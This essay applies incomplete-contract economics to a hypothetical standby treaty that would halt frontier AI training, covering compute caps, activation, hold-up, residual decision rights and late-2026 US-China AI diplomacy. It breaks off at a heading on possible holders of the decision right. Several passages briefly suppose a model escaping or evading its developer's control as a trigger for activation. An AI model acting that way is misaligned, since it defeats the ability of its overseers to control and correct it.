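# Incomplete contracts and the right to fill gaps in a standby AI halt treaty

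## What a standby AI halt treaty would be and why it would have gaps

A standby AI halt treaty would be an international agreement to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems. Governments would negotiate it before any crisis, and its main duties would take effect only once they had decided that training must stop. No such treaty exists, though the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft halt agreement in 2025. Any text that governments wrote years ahead would leave some points unsettled, because nobody can foresee which systems will exist when the halt begins, or who will be ahead. Economists have long studied the same problem in long-term business contracts. Their work bears on what a drafter should leave open and who should settle it later, and it helps explain how much a state whose participation is essential may extract from the others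 at that point.

### Frontier training and how a halt would work

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them by training. A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training a program feeds the model text in small pieces (tokens), measures how badly the model predicts the next piece, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. In later stages the developer rewards the model for completing tasks. Engineers measure the work in arithmetic operations and call the total the training compute. For the first stage they use a rule of thumb:

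C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Suppose that one specialised AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ten thousand such chips would finish the run in about 35 days, and one thousand would need most of a year.

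That arithmetic is why a halt looks enforceable at all. A big run ties up thousands of costly chips for weeks, in buildings that use a lot of power. A halt would begin with a limit on training compute. Each government would order the companies on its territory to stop any run above an agreed number of operations. To know whether the companies had obeyed, the parties would need a register of where the chips are, updated as owners sell or move them, and inspectors who could visit data centres and check what the chips are doing. Checking what the chips are doing would be the difficult part, because the same chips that train a new model also run existing models for customers. If the halt allowed ordinary use, inspectors would have to tell the two apart.

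### How it differs from a ban and from a promise to talk

An immediate ban takes effect when it becomes law. In September 2026, US lawmakers introduced a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act at once rather than wait for another warning shot. This is also an argument against a standby treaty, which is useful only if governments recognise when to activate it and still have time to act.

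The case for a standby treaty rests on consent, because some who reject a halt today concede that they might want one later. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that his company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A government with this view would refuse a ban but might still sign a treaty that required a halt only under certain conditions. Whether it complied when those conditions were met would depend largely on how the parties had written the terms.

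A promise to talk requires far less of governments than a halt treaty would. They must meet or keep a line of communication open, but they don't have to stop any training runs.

### The terms of art, in one example

Suppose twenty states sign a treaty whose central article requires each party to stop all large training runs on its territory when the treaty is activated. The negotiators could not agree on a numerical threshold for "large," so they left it out.

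The twenty have concluded a **standby agreement**, which states negotiate and accept in advance but whose main duties begin only on activation. **Activation** is the decision or event that brings these duties into effect. It might be a vote of the parties or an incident described in the treaty, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Minor duties, such as reporting chips to the register, could apply from the first day.

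Their treaty is also an **incomplete contract**, an agreement whose text does not cover what each party must do in every situation. All treaties are incomplete to some degree, but the gap here is deliberate and visible to everyone. What counts as "large" is an **open term**, a point that the parties put off until after signature.

Somebody must set the number later. The **residual decision right** (economists say residual control right) is the right to decide what the agreement has not settled. The twenty states could hold it jointly, so that each has a veto, or give it to a majority or to a panel of engineers. If the treaty names the holder, the parties know when they sign whose judgement they will have to accept, even though the number is still undecided.

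If the holders of that right cannot agree, the **default outcome** applies. If the default is that no run counts as large until all twenty have approved a figure, activating the treaty stops nothing, and a state that wants to go on training need only withhold its approval. If every run above 10^24 operations instead counts as large until they approve a different figure, the same state has a reason to negotiate quickly. If the treaty sets no default, each government decides for itself what "large" means.

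When the crisis comes, nineteen of the states have passed laws, trained inspectors and wound down research programmes. Much of this is **specific investment**, meaning money or effort that a party has put into one agreement and that is worth much less outside it. The twentieth state hosts a third of the world's large data centres. It is a **pivotal state**, meaning that the halt fails, legally or in practice, without its cooperation. It announces that it will accept a cap of 10^25 operations if the others first lift their tariffs on its steel. This is **hold-up**, which means using others' dependence on one's consent, after they have committed themselves, to extract better terms. As the steel tariffs show, the demand need not be related to AI.

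**Renegotiation**, by contrast, is a later change to agreed terms with the consent of the parties they bind. If the treaty set the cap at 10^25 and the parties later lowered it to 10^24, that would be renegotiation. Fixing a number at signature therefore does not fully protect against hold-up. If the number turns out badly, the parties need one another's consent to change it, and a pivotal state can demand concessions for that consent too.

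### Which terms negotiators could write now

The likely terms of a halt treaty fall into three groups, according to what stands in the way of settling them at signature.

Some gaps would remain only because governments had not yet drafted the terms or found the political will to agree on them. These include how much notice an inspection team must give, which buildings it may enter and which records it may copy, as well as duties of notification and the voting rules for activation. None of these depends on how AI develops in the next five years. Proposals for domestic law are already this detailed. Amodei's outline for US legislation, according to Common Dreams, includes independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor. Governments would argue hard over inspection,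 which exposes trade secrets and perhaps military ones, but they can already describe what is in dispute. The voting rules matter beyond activation because they can also determine who fills the treaty's other gaps.

Other terms depend on facts that nobody knows when the treaty is signed. The clearest example is the compute cap, because governments care about what a model can do, and compute is a stand-in for ability that becomes less accurate as methods improve. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then three years after signature a cap of 10^25 operations would allow models that would have taken 8 × 10^25 operations when the parties signed. Nobody can know the real rate of improvement in advance, so any fixed cap relies on a guess about it. The list of covered methods has the same weakness. A definition written around the first stage of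 training could miss the later stage that uses rewards, a model that learns by imitating a stronger one, or a run that its owner splits among many small sites.

One way around this difficulty is to measure the model instead of the run. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes limits that would move as safeguards improve, with a first threshold that depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One of the metrics OpenAI named is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight, on a geometric average, has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure means better prediction. Perplexity tracks ability more closely than a count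 of operations does, but it has drawbacks for a treaty. Inspectors can calculate a run's compute beforehand from the number of chips and days, although they can only forecast a model's perplexity until the model exists. Perplexity also varies with the test text and with how the model divides text into pieces, so the parties would have to agree on both. A moving limit is also an open term, since someone must decide when the safeguards have improved enough.

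Governments understand the remaining terms but cannot agree on them. The first is who pays for a halt. Stopped runs leave expensive data centres underused and cost a handful of companies their expected revenue, and the states that control the chip supply would bear burdens that other states would not. Individual firms already face this problem. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anews reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, under which a cautious developer would not lose ground to its rivals.

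How the halt ends is at least as divisive. It could lapse after a year unless the parties renew it, or last until a majority lifts it or until developers pass a safety test. A halt preserves the states' ranking in AI development on the day it is activated. The leader can accept that for a long time if nobody cheats, but the states behind will want an end date or a share of the leader's technology. One reason Amodei gives for opposing a pause is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government that shares this view will look at the clause on ending the halt before any other.

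The sorting is rough, because a cap left open for lack of facts will also favour one state over another once the facts are known. It still matters when deciding whether to leave a term open. By waiting, the parties can learn how much compute a dangerous model takes, but not who should pay, and in a crisis each will know more exactly what it stands to lose.

### Where diplomacy stood in early December 2026

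Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, has committed to slowing AI development, but their leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua University's CISS in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of AI incident alerts to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the talks left out chip export controls, the subject closest to what a halt would need. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and saw room only for narrower cooperation.

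The summit in Washington that week confirmed this. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), listed a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text, quoted by ChinaTechNews.com in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical, except that it uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for AI in general. Neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. So negotiators left even a duty of notification as an open term, though they could have written it in full.

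Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In mid-November the channel was still not operating, and the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That accord ties the United States more closely to nine partners in protecting AI supply chains. China is not one of them, and its foreign ministry objected to closed groupings in the sector.

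Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In its own account, China referred to keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An understanding of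 this sort has gaps in almost every part and no known rule for filling them.

On the day of the meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi had sounded more supportive of regulation over the summer, when he called for more laws and for early-warning and emergency-response systems, but his call did not include a commitment to stop anything. AI100, a research project on AI's effects on society, concluded on 10 November that the international summits and declarations since 2023 have neither legal force nor normative effect, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*.

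In early December, the firmest upcoming dates were in a domestic arrangement between the White House and six companies. CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones the White House announced limits training. Trump and Xi were due to meet once more in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

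## When it pays to leave a treaty term open

A government may leave a compute cap blank because it lacks facts, because drafting would take too long, or because it doubts that anyone could apply the finished clause. Economists give similar reasons for gaps in business contracts. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, surveyed this work and found no agreed definition of an incomplete contract, but noted that most authors start from one or more of three difficulties. The parties may not foresee every situation, they may foresee too many to be worth writing down, or a court may be unable to establish later which one occurred. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, had already made the last point.

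All three difficulties arise in a halt treaty. A list of covered training methods cannot include a method that nobody has invented. The parties could foresee the need for a cap that varies with chip type, algorithmic efficiency and safeguard quality, but with ten grades of each, the annex would need 1,000 entries. And if the parties agreed to halt once a model could evade its developer's control, they would have to establish whether a particular model could do so. The laboratory that built the model would hold much of the evidence, and that laboratory might be in the country with the most to lose from a halt.

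Verification is hard even where courts can compel the parties. *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* describes how firms often write a simple contract, renegotiate once they know more, and rely on reputation, repeated dealings and reciprocity to keep one another honest. Courts can rarely compel governments, so governments depend on these informal pressures even more.

A contract can leave a point open and still set rules around it. Tirole's example is the patent. A state could instead pay inventors a prize equal to the value of their invention to society, but that value is hard to describe before the invention exists, and people may not trust a judge to set it afterwards. A patent avoids both tasks by giving the inventor control of the invention. A treaty can do the equivalent by assigning the residual decision right.

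### How writing costs shape an agreement

Horn, Maggi and Staiger (2006), in *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts*, asked how much a trade agreement should specify if every item takes effort to write. Writing one can take a lot of work. The World Trade Organization's agreement fills some 24,000 pages and took about eight years to negotiate, and after more than fifty years of talks governments still had no concise definition of a subsidy.

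In their model, a country imports a good whose consumption causes pollution at home. The two trading partners together do best if the country taxes consumption by the amount of the harm, whether the good is imported or made at home. But a large importer gains by taxing imports more heavily than that, because when it buys less, the world price falls and foreign producers bear part of the cost. The agreement exists to restrain this temptation. The governments sign it before they know how harmful the pollution will be.

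The cost of writing the agreement is

C = cp × np + cs × ns

where np is the number of policies that the agreement names, ns is the number of uncertain facts on which its obligations depend, and cp and cs are the costs of including one policy and one fact. These costs cover both defining an item and checking it later. The import tax and the production subsidy in the model each combine two policies, so an agreement that covers both names four. If every item costs 1, the governments have five agreements to compare.

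| Agreement | Writing cost |
|---|---|
| Import tax and subsidy both vary with the pollution | 5 |
| Import tax and subsidy both fixed | 4 |
| Import tax varies with the pollution, subsidy not mentioned | 3 |
| Import tax fixed, subsidy not mentioned | 2 |
| No agreement | 0 |

Horn and colleagues call an obligation rigid if it stays the same whatever happens. If the agreement doesn't cover a policy, each government has discretion to set that policy alone.

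When writing costs are close to zero, the full agreement is best. As they rise, the governments simplify the agreement, until none is worth writing. Every useful agreement covers the import tax, because if only the subsidy were covered, the importer would adjust its import tax to return the world price to the level it wanted. Between the two extremes, setting a fixed number does little harm when there is little uncertainty. Leaving out the subsidy does little harm when it is a poor substitute for the import tax, or when the country is too small to move world prices.

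The harm from fixing one term and the harm from leaving another open can offset each other. Suppose the agreement fixes the import tax at a level that suits average pollution, and the pollution turns out to be severe. A government free to set its own subsidy will cut it, as it should, though it will also set it partly with the world price in mind. Fixing the subsidy as well can therefore leave the two countries worse off, even before they count the cost of writing the extra clause. This result depends on what is uncertain. If the governments know the pollution but not the future demand for imports, leaving the subsidy open makes a fixed import tax more harmful. They may then do best with an escape clause that lets a government raise its import tax when demand is high.

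The lesson about substitutes is probably the most useful one for a halt treaty. Suppose the treaty caps compute in the first stage of training and does not mention the later, reward-based stage. A company that reaches the cap can move its chips to the later stage, which is a close substitute. Leaving that stage to each government would therefore seriously weaken the cap, especially in a country with many chips. But the treaty can leave the penalty for a breach to national law, because whether a government uses fines, licences or criminal law matters much less to the others as long as its companies obey.

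The model leaves out two problems that a halt treaty would face. Horn and colleagues assume that every government complies. They also treat silence as permission for each government to act alone, so nobody has to negotiate the missing term later. If a halt treaty left its compute cap open, the parties would have to settle it together, possibly in the middle of a crisis, and both the delay and the bargaining would leave them somewhat worse off.

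### Three ways to write a compute cap

Suppose the states that want a halt must choose how to treat the cap when they sign the treaty. The figures are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and cover only those states' losses.

If the parties fix the cap now, they lose 2 to drafting. They lose another 40 if the cap proves wrong by the time of activation, because a wrong cap allows dangerous runs or stops so much harmless work that support for the halt collapses. If they leave the cap open, they lose 10 to delay while they negotiate and 8 in concessions to a state whose consent they need.

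A third option is to write a provisional cap and let a standing body revise it. The states again lose 2 to drafting, and they also lose 3 in sovereignty because they must accept revised caps they might have rejected. A wrong cap now does only 12 in damage before the body corrects it.

If q is the chance that the cap proves wrong, the expected losses are:

- fixed cap: 2 + 40q
- open cap: 10 + 8 = 18
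- provisional cap: 2 + 3 + 12q

The first two are equal when q is 0.4, so that the cap has a 60% chance of staying right.

| Chance that the cap stays right | Fixed cap | Open cap | Provisional cap | Sovereignty cost above which the provisional cap is no longer cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 18 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 18 | 18 | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| 40% | 26 | 18 | 12.2 | 8.8 |

The last column comes from replacing the sovereignty cost of 3 with an unknown, s. The provisional cap is better than the fixed one when s is below 28q, and better than the open one when s is below 16 − 12q, so the lower limit applies. If the cap has an 80% chance of staying right, the limit is 5.6, set by the comparison with the fixed cap. At 40%, the limit is 8.8, set by the comparison with the open cap. The states should be willing to give up the most sovereignty at 60%, where the fixed and open caps are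 equally good. If s stays at 3, the fixed cap is best only when it has a better than 89% chance of staying right.

These results assume that the standing body acts. If it deadlocks, the wrong cap stays in force and the loss is 40 instead of 12. At 80%, the provisional cap remains the best option unless the body deadlocks in more than about 46% of the cases where it has to act. At 40%, that threshold is about 35%. A body in which every large AI power has a veto could easily deadlock more often than either threshold allows.

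The estimate of 8 for concessions is just as uncertain, because it depends on how badly the other states need the one asking and on who has the right to fill the gap. If the asking state could extract 24, the loss from an open cap would be 34, and a fixed cap would be better whenever it had more than a 20% chance of staying right.

The choice also depends on whose losses count. A concession is a loss to the states that make it but a gain to the state that receives it. Horn and colleagues look for the agreement that is best for all countries together, so a pure transfer cancels out. The loss from leaving the cap open would then be only 10, and fixing it would be better only if the fixed cap had more than an 80% chance of staying right. Advice based on the joint interest of all parties will therefore favour open terms more often than the states that expect to make the concessions would like.

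### Can a procedure replace the missing details?

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) questioned whether unforeseen details must cause any loss. Economic models of incomplete contracts assume that the parties weigh their expected gains before they sign, so the parties must have some idea of what they may gain or lose, even if they can't say what will cause the gain or loss. Maskin and Tirole argued that the parties can therefore write a contract about the gains and losses alone. They fill in the physical details later, when they can describe them, through a procedure that rewards honesty.

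*The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts* (Schmitz 2001) gives a simple example of such a procedure. A buyer and a seller both know what a good is worth and what it costs, but the court does not. Each reports both figures to the court. If the reports match and the value covers the cost, they trade at the reported value. If the reports differ, there is no trade and nobody pays. When one side tells the truth, the other does best by telling it too. The two could coordinate on the same lie, but theorists have designed more elaborate procedures that rule this out.

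Maskin and Tirole's result requires that the parties be able to attach probabilities to their possible gains and losses. The best contract must also treat two situations alike if they differ only in physical detail and not in what either side gains. The basic version of the result also requires that the parties be able to commit not to renegotiate.

Tirole shows why the last condition matters. A research firm promises a buyer an invention that neither can yet describe, and they agree on a price of 80. The firm succeeds, and the invention is worth 100 to the buyer, but the buyer refuses it and claims it is useless. The court cannot tell whether this is true, so under the contract the buyer owes nothing. Both sides know they would lose a gain of 100 without a deal, so they bargain again. If they split the gain equally, the buyer pays 50. The firm can foresee this when it signs, so the promise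 of 80 gives it no more reason to work hard than a promise of 50 would. Tirole finds that no contract can secure the firm more than half the gain in this setting.

Other economists based their replies on renegotiation and complexity. Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, studied two parties who can trade in any of n ways, only one of which will prove efficient, and who cannot rule out renegotiation. As n grows, even the best long-term contract loses its advantage over waiting to contract until the efficient trade is known. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, answered Maskin and Tirole directly with a model that gives incomplete contracts a rigorous basis.

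Maskin and Tirole had already shown that their result survives renegotiation if the parties are at least slightly risk-averse, and Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, repeated the criticism of the theory's foundations while praising its practical insights. Lyon and Rasmusen (2001), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*, objected that Hart and Moore's result relies on one party being able to extort money by threatening an action that would hurt both. Without that threat, a contract that simply gives the buyer an option to buy works well even in very complex settings. *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* describes another remedy, in which one party sets the terms of trade and the other has an option to accept them that never expires.

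States find it hard to rule out renegotiation. Suppose a halt treaty required each party to report how dangerous the newest models were, and required every large data centre to close for a year if the reports differed. All the parties would want to avoid the closure, and they could agree to amend the treaty the day after the reports came in. A government that expected this would not fear the penalty. Lyon and Rasmusen's objection is also weaker here than in business, because governments do threaten actions that would harm themselves. For example, a state that fears advanced AI may still threaten to keep training it.

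Complexity affects some terms more than others. The list of covered training methods resembles Segal's setting, because there may be many possible methods and the parties do not know which will be dangerous. A compute cap, by contrast, is a single number, so the drafters can easily describe every value it might take. They could even write a formula that lowers the cap as algorithms improve, if they had a measure of improvement that all parties could check and none could manipulate. With such a measure, they would have much less reason to leave the cap open.

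### Writing a term down to prevent a later quarrel

Delay and concessions hurt the parties before they settle an open term. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) describes a further problem that arises afterwards. It argues that people judge what they deserve by what their contract allows. If the contract allows several outcomes, each side tends to feel entitled to the one it likes best. A side that gets less still does what a court could force it to do, but withholds the voluntary cooperation that makes a deal work. Hart and Moore call this shading. Their example is a wedding caterer who feels underpaid and skimps on the ingredients of the cake.

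Suppose a halt treaty provides that chip-exporting states will receive between $10 billion and $20 billion a year for lost sales. The exporters feel entitled to $20 billion, and the states that pay feel that $10 billion is enough. They settle on $15 billion, so each side falls $5 billion short of what it thinks it deserves. In Hart and Moore's model, each side then withholds enough cooperation to cost the other a fixed fraction of the withholding side's shortfall. If the fraction is 0.4, each side loses $2 billion and the total loss is $4 billion. The total would be the same if they settled on $12 billion, because the exporters would be $8 billion short and the payers $2 billion. If the treaty had fixed the payment at $15 billion from the start, neither side would have felt entitled to better terms, and the loss would be zero.

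Shading might mean that a government admits inspectors but takes weeks to issue their visas, or answers questions about a data centre without mentioning the one next door. A halt depends heavily on cooperation that the treaty doesn't spell out, because no text can list every helpful act.

A fixed term cannot adapt when circumstances change. Hart and Moore conclude that parties should fix the terms on which their interests conflict most sharply, such as price, and leave more freedom where they conflict less, such as the exact nature of the goods. In a halt treaty, it would therefore be more important to fix the compensation formula and the conditions for ending the halt than the technical definitions. Unfortunately, governments also find compensation and the conditions for ending the halt the hardest terms to agree on.

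An experiment in *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart, Fehr and Zehnder, 2011) gives the theory some support. Flexible contracts led to significant shading and rigid ones to much less, although on standard economic assumptions the flexible ones should have done better. It is unclear how far this applies to governments. A foreign ministry has lawyers and instructions, and may hold back cooperation for strategic reasons unrelated to feeling cheated.

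The theory also assumes that the parties sign under fairly competitive conditions, when each could still choose another partner. The bride's family can choose among many caterers six months before the wedding but not in the last week. The United States and China never have an alternative to each other, so either might feel that the other had imposed a fixed term. Hart and Moore accept that outside comparisons can also shape what people feel they deserve. When such comparisons are strong, it may be best to postpone the contract. For example, a government that saw a rival win better terms in a chip deal might stop seeing the figure in the halt treaty as fair.

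### How incomplete treaties are in practice

Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, tried to measure incompleteness in a random sample of about 140 treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She drew them from the United Nations Treaty Series, the collection of agreements that states register with the UN, and at least two trained coders read each one. The sample ends in 1986, so it includes no treaty on a technology like AI.

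Koremenos combined five features of each treaty into a score for completeness. A treaty counts as more complete if it is precisely worded, is long, has annexes, and refers to other agreements that may fill its gaps. It counts as less complete if the problem it addresses is complex, because three pages may be enough to cover forest fires but not exchange rates. On precision alone, a 1982 tax treaty between Italy and Australia ranks near the top, with whole articles devoted to definitions. The Genocide Convention of 1948 is in the vaguest group. Its definition of genocide does not make clear whether political groups are protected, and it remains disputed whether states must intervene militarily to prevent genocide.

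She then tested a prediction from contract theory that parties who leave gaps are more likely to give an arbitrator or court the power to settle disputes. When she measured completeness by adding up the five features, its correlation with such delegation was −0.027, effectively zero. She also measured it with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for what the five features have in common. By that measure, more complete treaties contained less delegation, as the theory predicts, with a statistically significant correlation of −0.451.

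Koremenos regards the second result as strong support and suggests that factor analysis measures completeness with less error. That is plausible, because in a simple sum a feature that varies widely, such as length, can outweigh the rest. But the finding depends on the choice of method, and nobody can check which method is right because completeness can't be observed directly. The score also doesn't distinguish gaps that negotiators left on purpose from gaps caused by careless drafting.

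Her data are clearer on how often states sign treaties without knowing how matters will develop. She found this uncertainty behind 66% of the agreements and 68% of those on security. Her earlier work on the same sample found that states facing more uncertainty were more likely to give a treaty an end date. Like a provisional cap, an end date limits how long a wrong term can do harm. Only about half of the agreements have any provision for settling disputes. Even where they do, an arbitrator usually rules on what a state has already done, whereas the parties to a halt treaty would need a missing compute cap set before the halt could begin.

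## Who fills the gaps, and how a needed state can exploit them

How the parties settled a missing compute cap would depend heavily on who held the residual decision right.

Economists came to study this right by asking why one firm would buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), a Nobel lecture, answers with the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two owners sign a long-term contract for coal, but they cannot list every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, they find that ash is the problem, because coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The mine's owner can now demand a high price for cleaner coal, because it would be expensive for the plant to bring coal from anywhere else.

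A careful plant owner anticipates this and may build at an equal distance from several mines, accepting higher transport costs, or buy the mine before he builds. Governments that expected similar treatment under a halt treaty might likewise keep a training programme in reserve, or put off hiring inspectors until they knew the final terms. Much of the damage from hold-up would therefore come from such precautions, before anyone made a demand.

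### How the right affects what each side invests

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) treats owning something as holding the residual rights over it, which are the rights to decide how it is used when the contract doesn't specify. If a publisher's contract with a printer doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one.

Their model has four steps. Two firms sign a contract that settles little more than who holds the residual rights. Each manager then makes an investment that the other can see but no court could verify. A decision then arises that nobody could have described when they signed. If the managers fail to agree, whoever holds the right decides alone and in his own interest. That would usually waste money, so in the last step they bargain, choose the decision that is best for the two firms combined, and split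 the gain equally.

The bargaining in this model always ends well. The losses come from the investments, because each manager knows beforehand how the bargaining will go. What he gets back from investing a little more is

½ × (return if the talks fail) + ½ × (return under the decision they agree on).

The talks never fail in the model, but half of each manager's incentive to invest comes from what would happen if they did. Holding the right improves a manager's position in that case, so the holder invests more and the other manager invests less.

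An example with illustrative figures shows who should hold the right to fill gaps. State A can make an investment that costs 40 and adds 60 to the value of an agreement, and State B can make one that costs 12 and adds 20. Suppose that, without a deal, a state with the right could still secure the whole return on its investment, and a state without it could secure nothing. If each state held the right only over its own facilities, each could secure half of its return without a deal.

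| Who decides | A's return (cost 40) | B's return (cost 12) | Who invests | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | A | 20 |
| B | 30 | 20 | B | 8 |
| Each over its own facilities | 45 | 15 | Both | 28 |

Dividing the right is best here because it gives both states enough reason to invest. If A's investment cost 50, its return of 45 under a divided right would no longer cover it. Dividing the right would then yield only B's gain of 8, while giving it all to A would yield 10. This is consistent with Grossman and Hart's rule that one side should hold the right if its investment matters much more, and that the two should divide it if both investments matter. They add that the holder may invest too much. For example, a state that could set the cap alone might overspend on watching its rivals to strengthen its bargaining position.

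Grossman and Hart found some support for the rule in American insurance. An agent who owns his client list can take his clients to another insurer. Agents influence renewals most in property and casualty insurance, where policies are short and good service on a claim matters. About 65% of premiums there came from agents who owned their lists, compared with about 12% in life insurance. The pattern fits the theory, though other differences between the two markets could also contribute.

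### One veto too many

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extended the theory to larger groups. In its example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later split the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon. He would get only 80, so he does not learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef splits it with him alone and gets 120, so he learns. The skipper adds nothing to the meal and anyone could replace him, but if he owns the yacht, his veto is enough to deter the chef from learning.

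A halt treaty could run into the same trouble over verification. In an illustrative case, a halt is worth 60 to three states together, or 120 if state A first spends 25 on equipment and inspectors that make cheating easier to detect. The spending is worthwhile because it raises the net value from 60 to 95.

Suppose all three states must consent to the final terms and they split the value equally. A nets 15 if it invests (it receives 40) and 20 if it does not, so it does not invest, and the halt is worth 60. Now suppose the halt needs only A and B. A nets 35 if it invests (it receives 60) and 30 if it does not, so it invests. More generally, A invests only if it expects to keep more than 25 of the extra 60, or about 42%.

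The third state, C, loses too. It receives 20 because A did not invest. If C could promise in advance to ask for no more than 25, A and B would split the rest. A would then net 22.5 by investing and 17.5 by not investing, so it would invest. C would have 25 and B 47.5, and all three would be better off than with 20 each. But A has to believe that C will not demand more once the money is spent.

Another remedy is to share the cost when the states sign. Hart notes that hold-up does not harm an investment that a contract can specify, because the other side can pay for it up front. Treaty partners could pay for cameras and chip registers this way. It would be much harder to write a clause that made a government search its own laboratories diligently, and diligent searches may matter more than the equipment.

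Hart and Moore drew several rules from their model. At most one party should have a veto over any asset. If only one party invests, it should hold the right. So should a party that the others cannot do without, even if it invests nothing. The others must come to terms with that party anyway, so giving the right to someone else would only add another claimant. If no party can do without any of the others, it makes no difference who holds the right.

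The rule against shared vetoes applies when an investment consists of skills that leave with the person who has them. Joint ownership may be better when two parties together build something that either could keep and sell, because a party with no claim on the result would have no reason to help build it. In verification, a shared chip register is closer to this exception than a national corps of inspectors, which its government could withdraw.

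### What changes when the parties are states

Hart and Moore assume that the parties can enforce any allocation of rights they agree on. In their model, owning an asset means being able to shut others out of it, and courts and police back up that ability. A treaty could give an international body the right to set the compute cap, but the body could not lock a government out of data centres in its own territory.

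The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who knows much less than a subordinate may approve whatever the subordinate proposes. Similarly, a treaty body that relied on a laboratory's own tests might have formal authority over the cap while the laboratory largely set it. Hart makes a related point about the coal mine. If only the current manager could run the mine, buying it would gain the power plant little, because the manager could demand a huge raise for digging the cleaner coal.

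States obey an unwelcome decision only as long as obeying serves them better than breaking with the others. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) worked out when this is true for two states that each gain in the short run by cheating. An agreement holds more easily if the states care about the future, if they detect cheating quickly, if cheating gains them little, and if they would lose a lot from a breakdown. Between equally strong states, lopsided deals are the hardest to enforce, because the state that gets less has more reason to cheat. A treaty can therefore give a majority the right to fill gaps, but the majority can use it only within limits that the outvoted state will tolerate.

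This weakens the theory's advice about who should own what, but not its account of hold-up, which can happen without a formal veto. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) describes hold-up in climate talks. A country that has already paid for wind and solar power can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others ask it for deeper cuts. A country that has invested less finds cuts expensive and holds up the talks until it gets easier terms. When governments foresee this, they invest less before each round. Harstad finds that a series of short agreements can leave countries worse off than no agreement.

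A halt could penalize preparation in the same way. A government that had already moved its companies away from very large training runs could accept a tight cap with little disruption, and its partners would probably ask it to, while a government that had let its companies build only for such runs could plead hardship.

Harstad relies on theory because he counted two global climate agreements when he wrote, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and two are too few to learn much from.

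### Five possible holders

The verification example makes it possible to compare the main candidates for the residual decision right.

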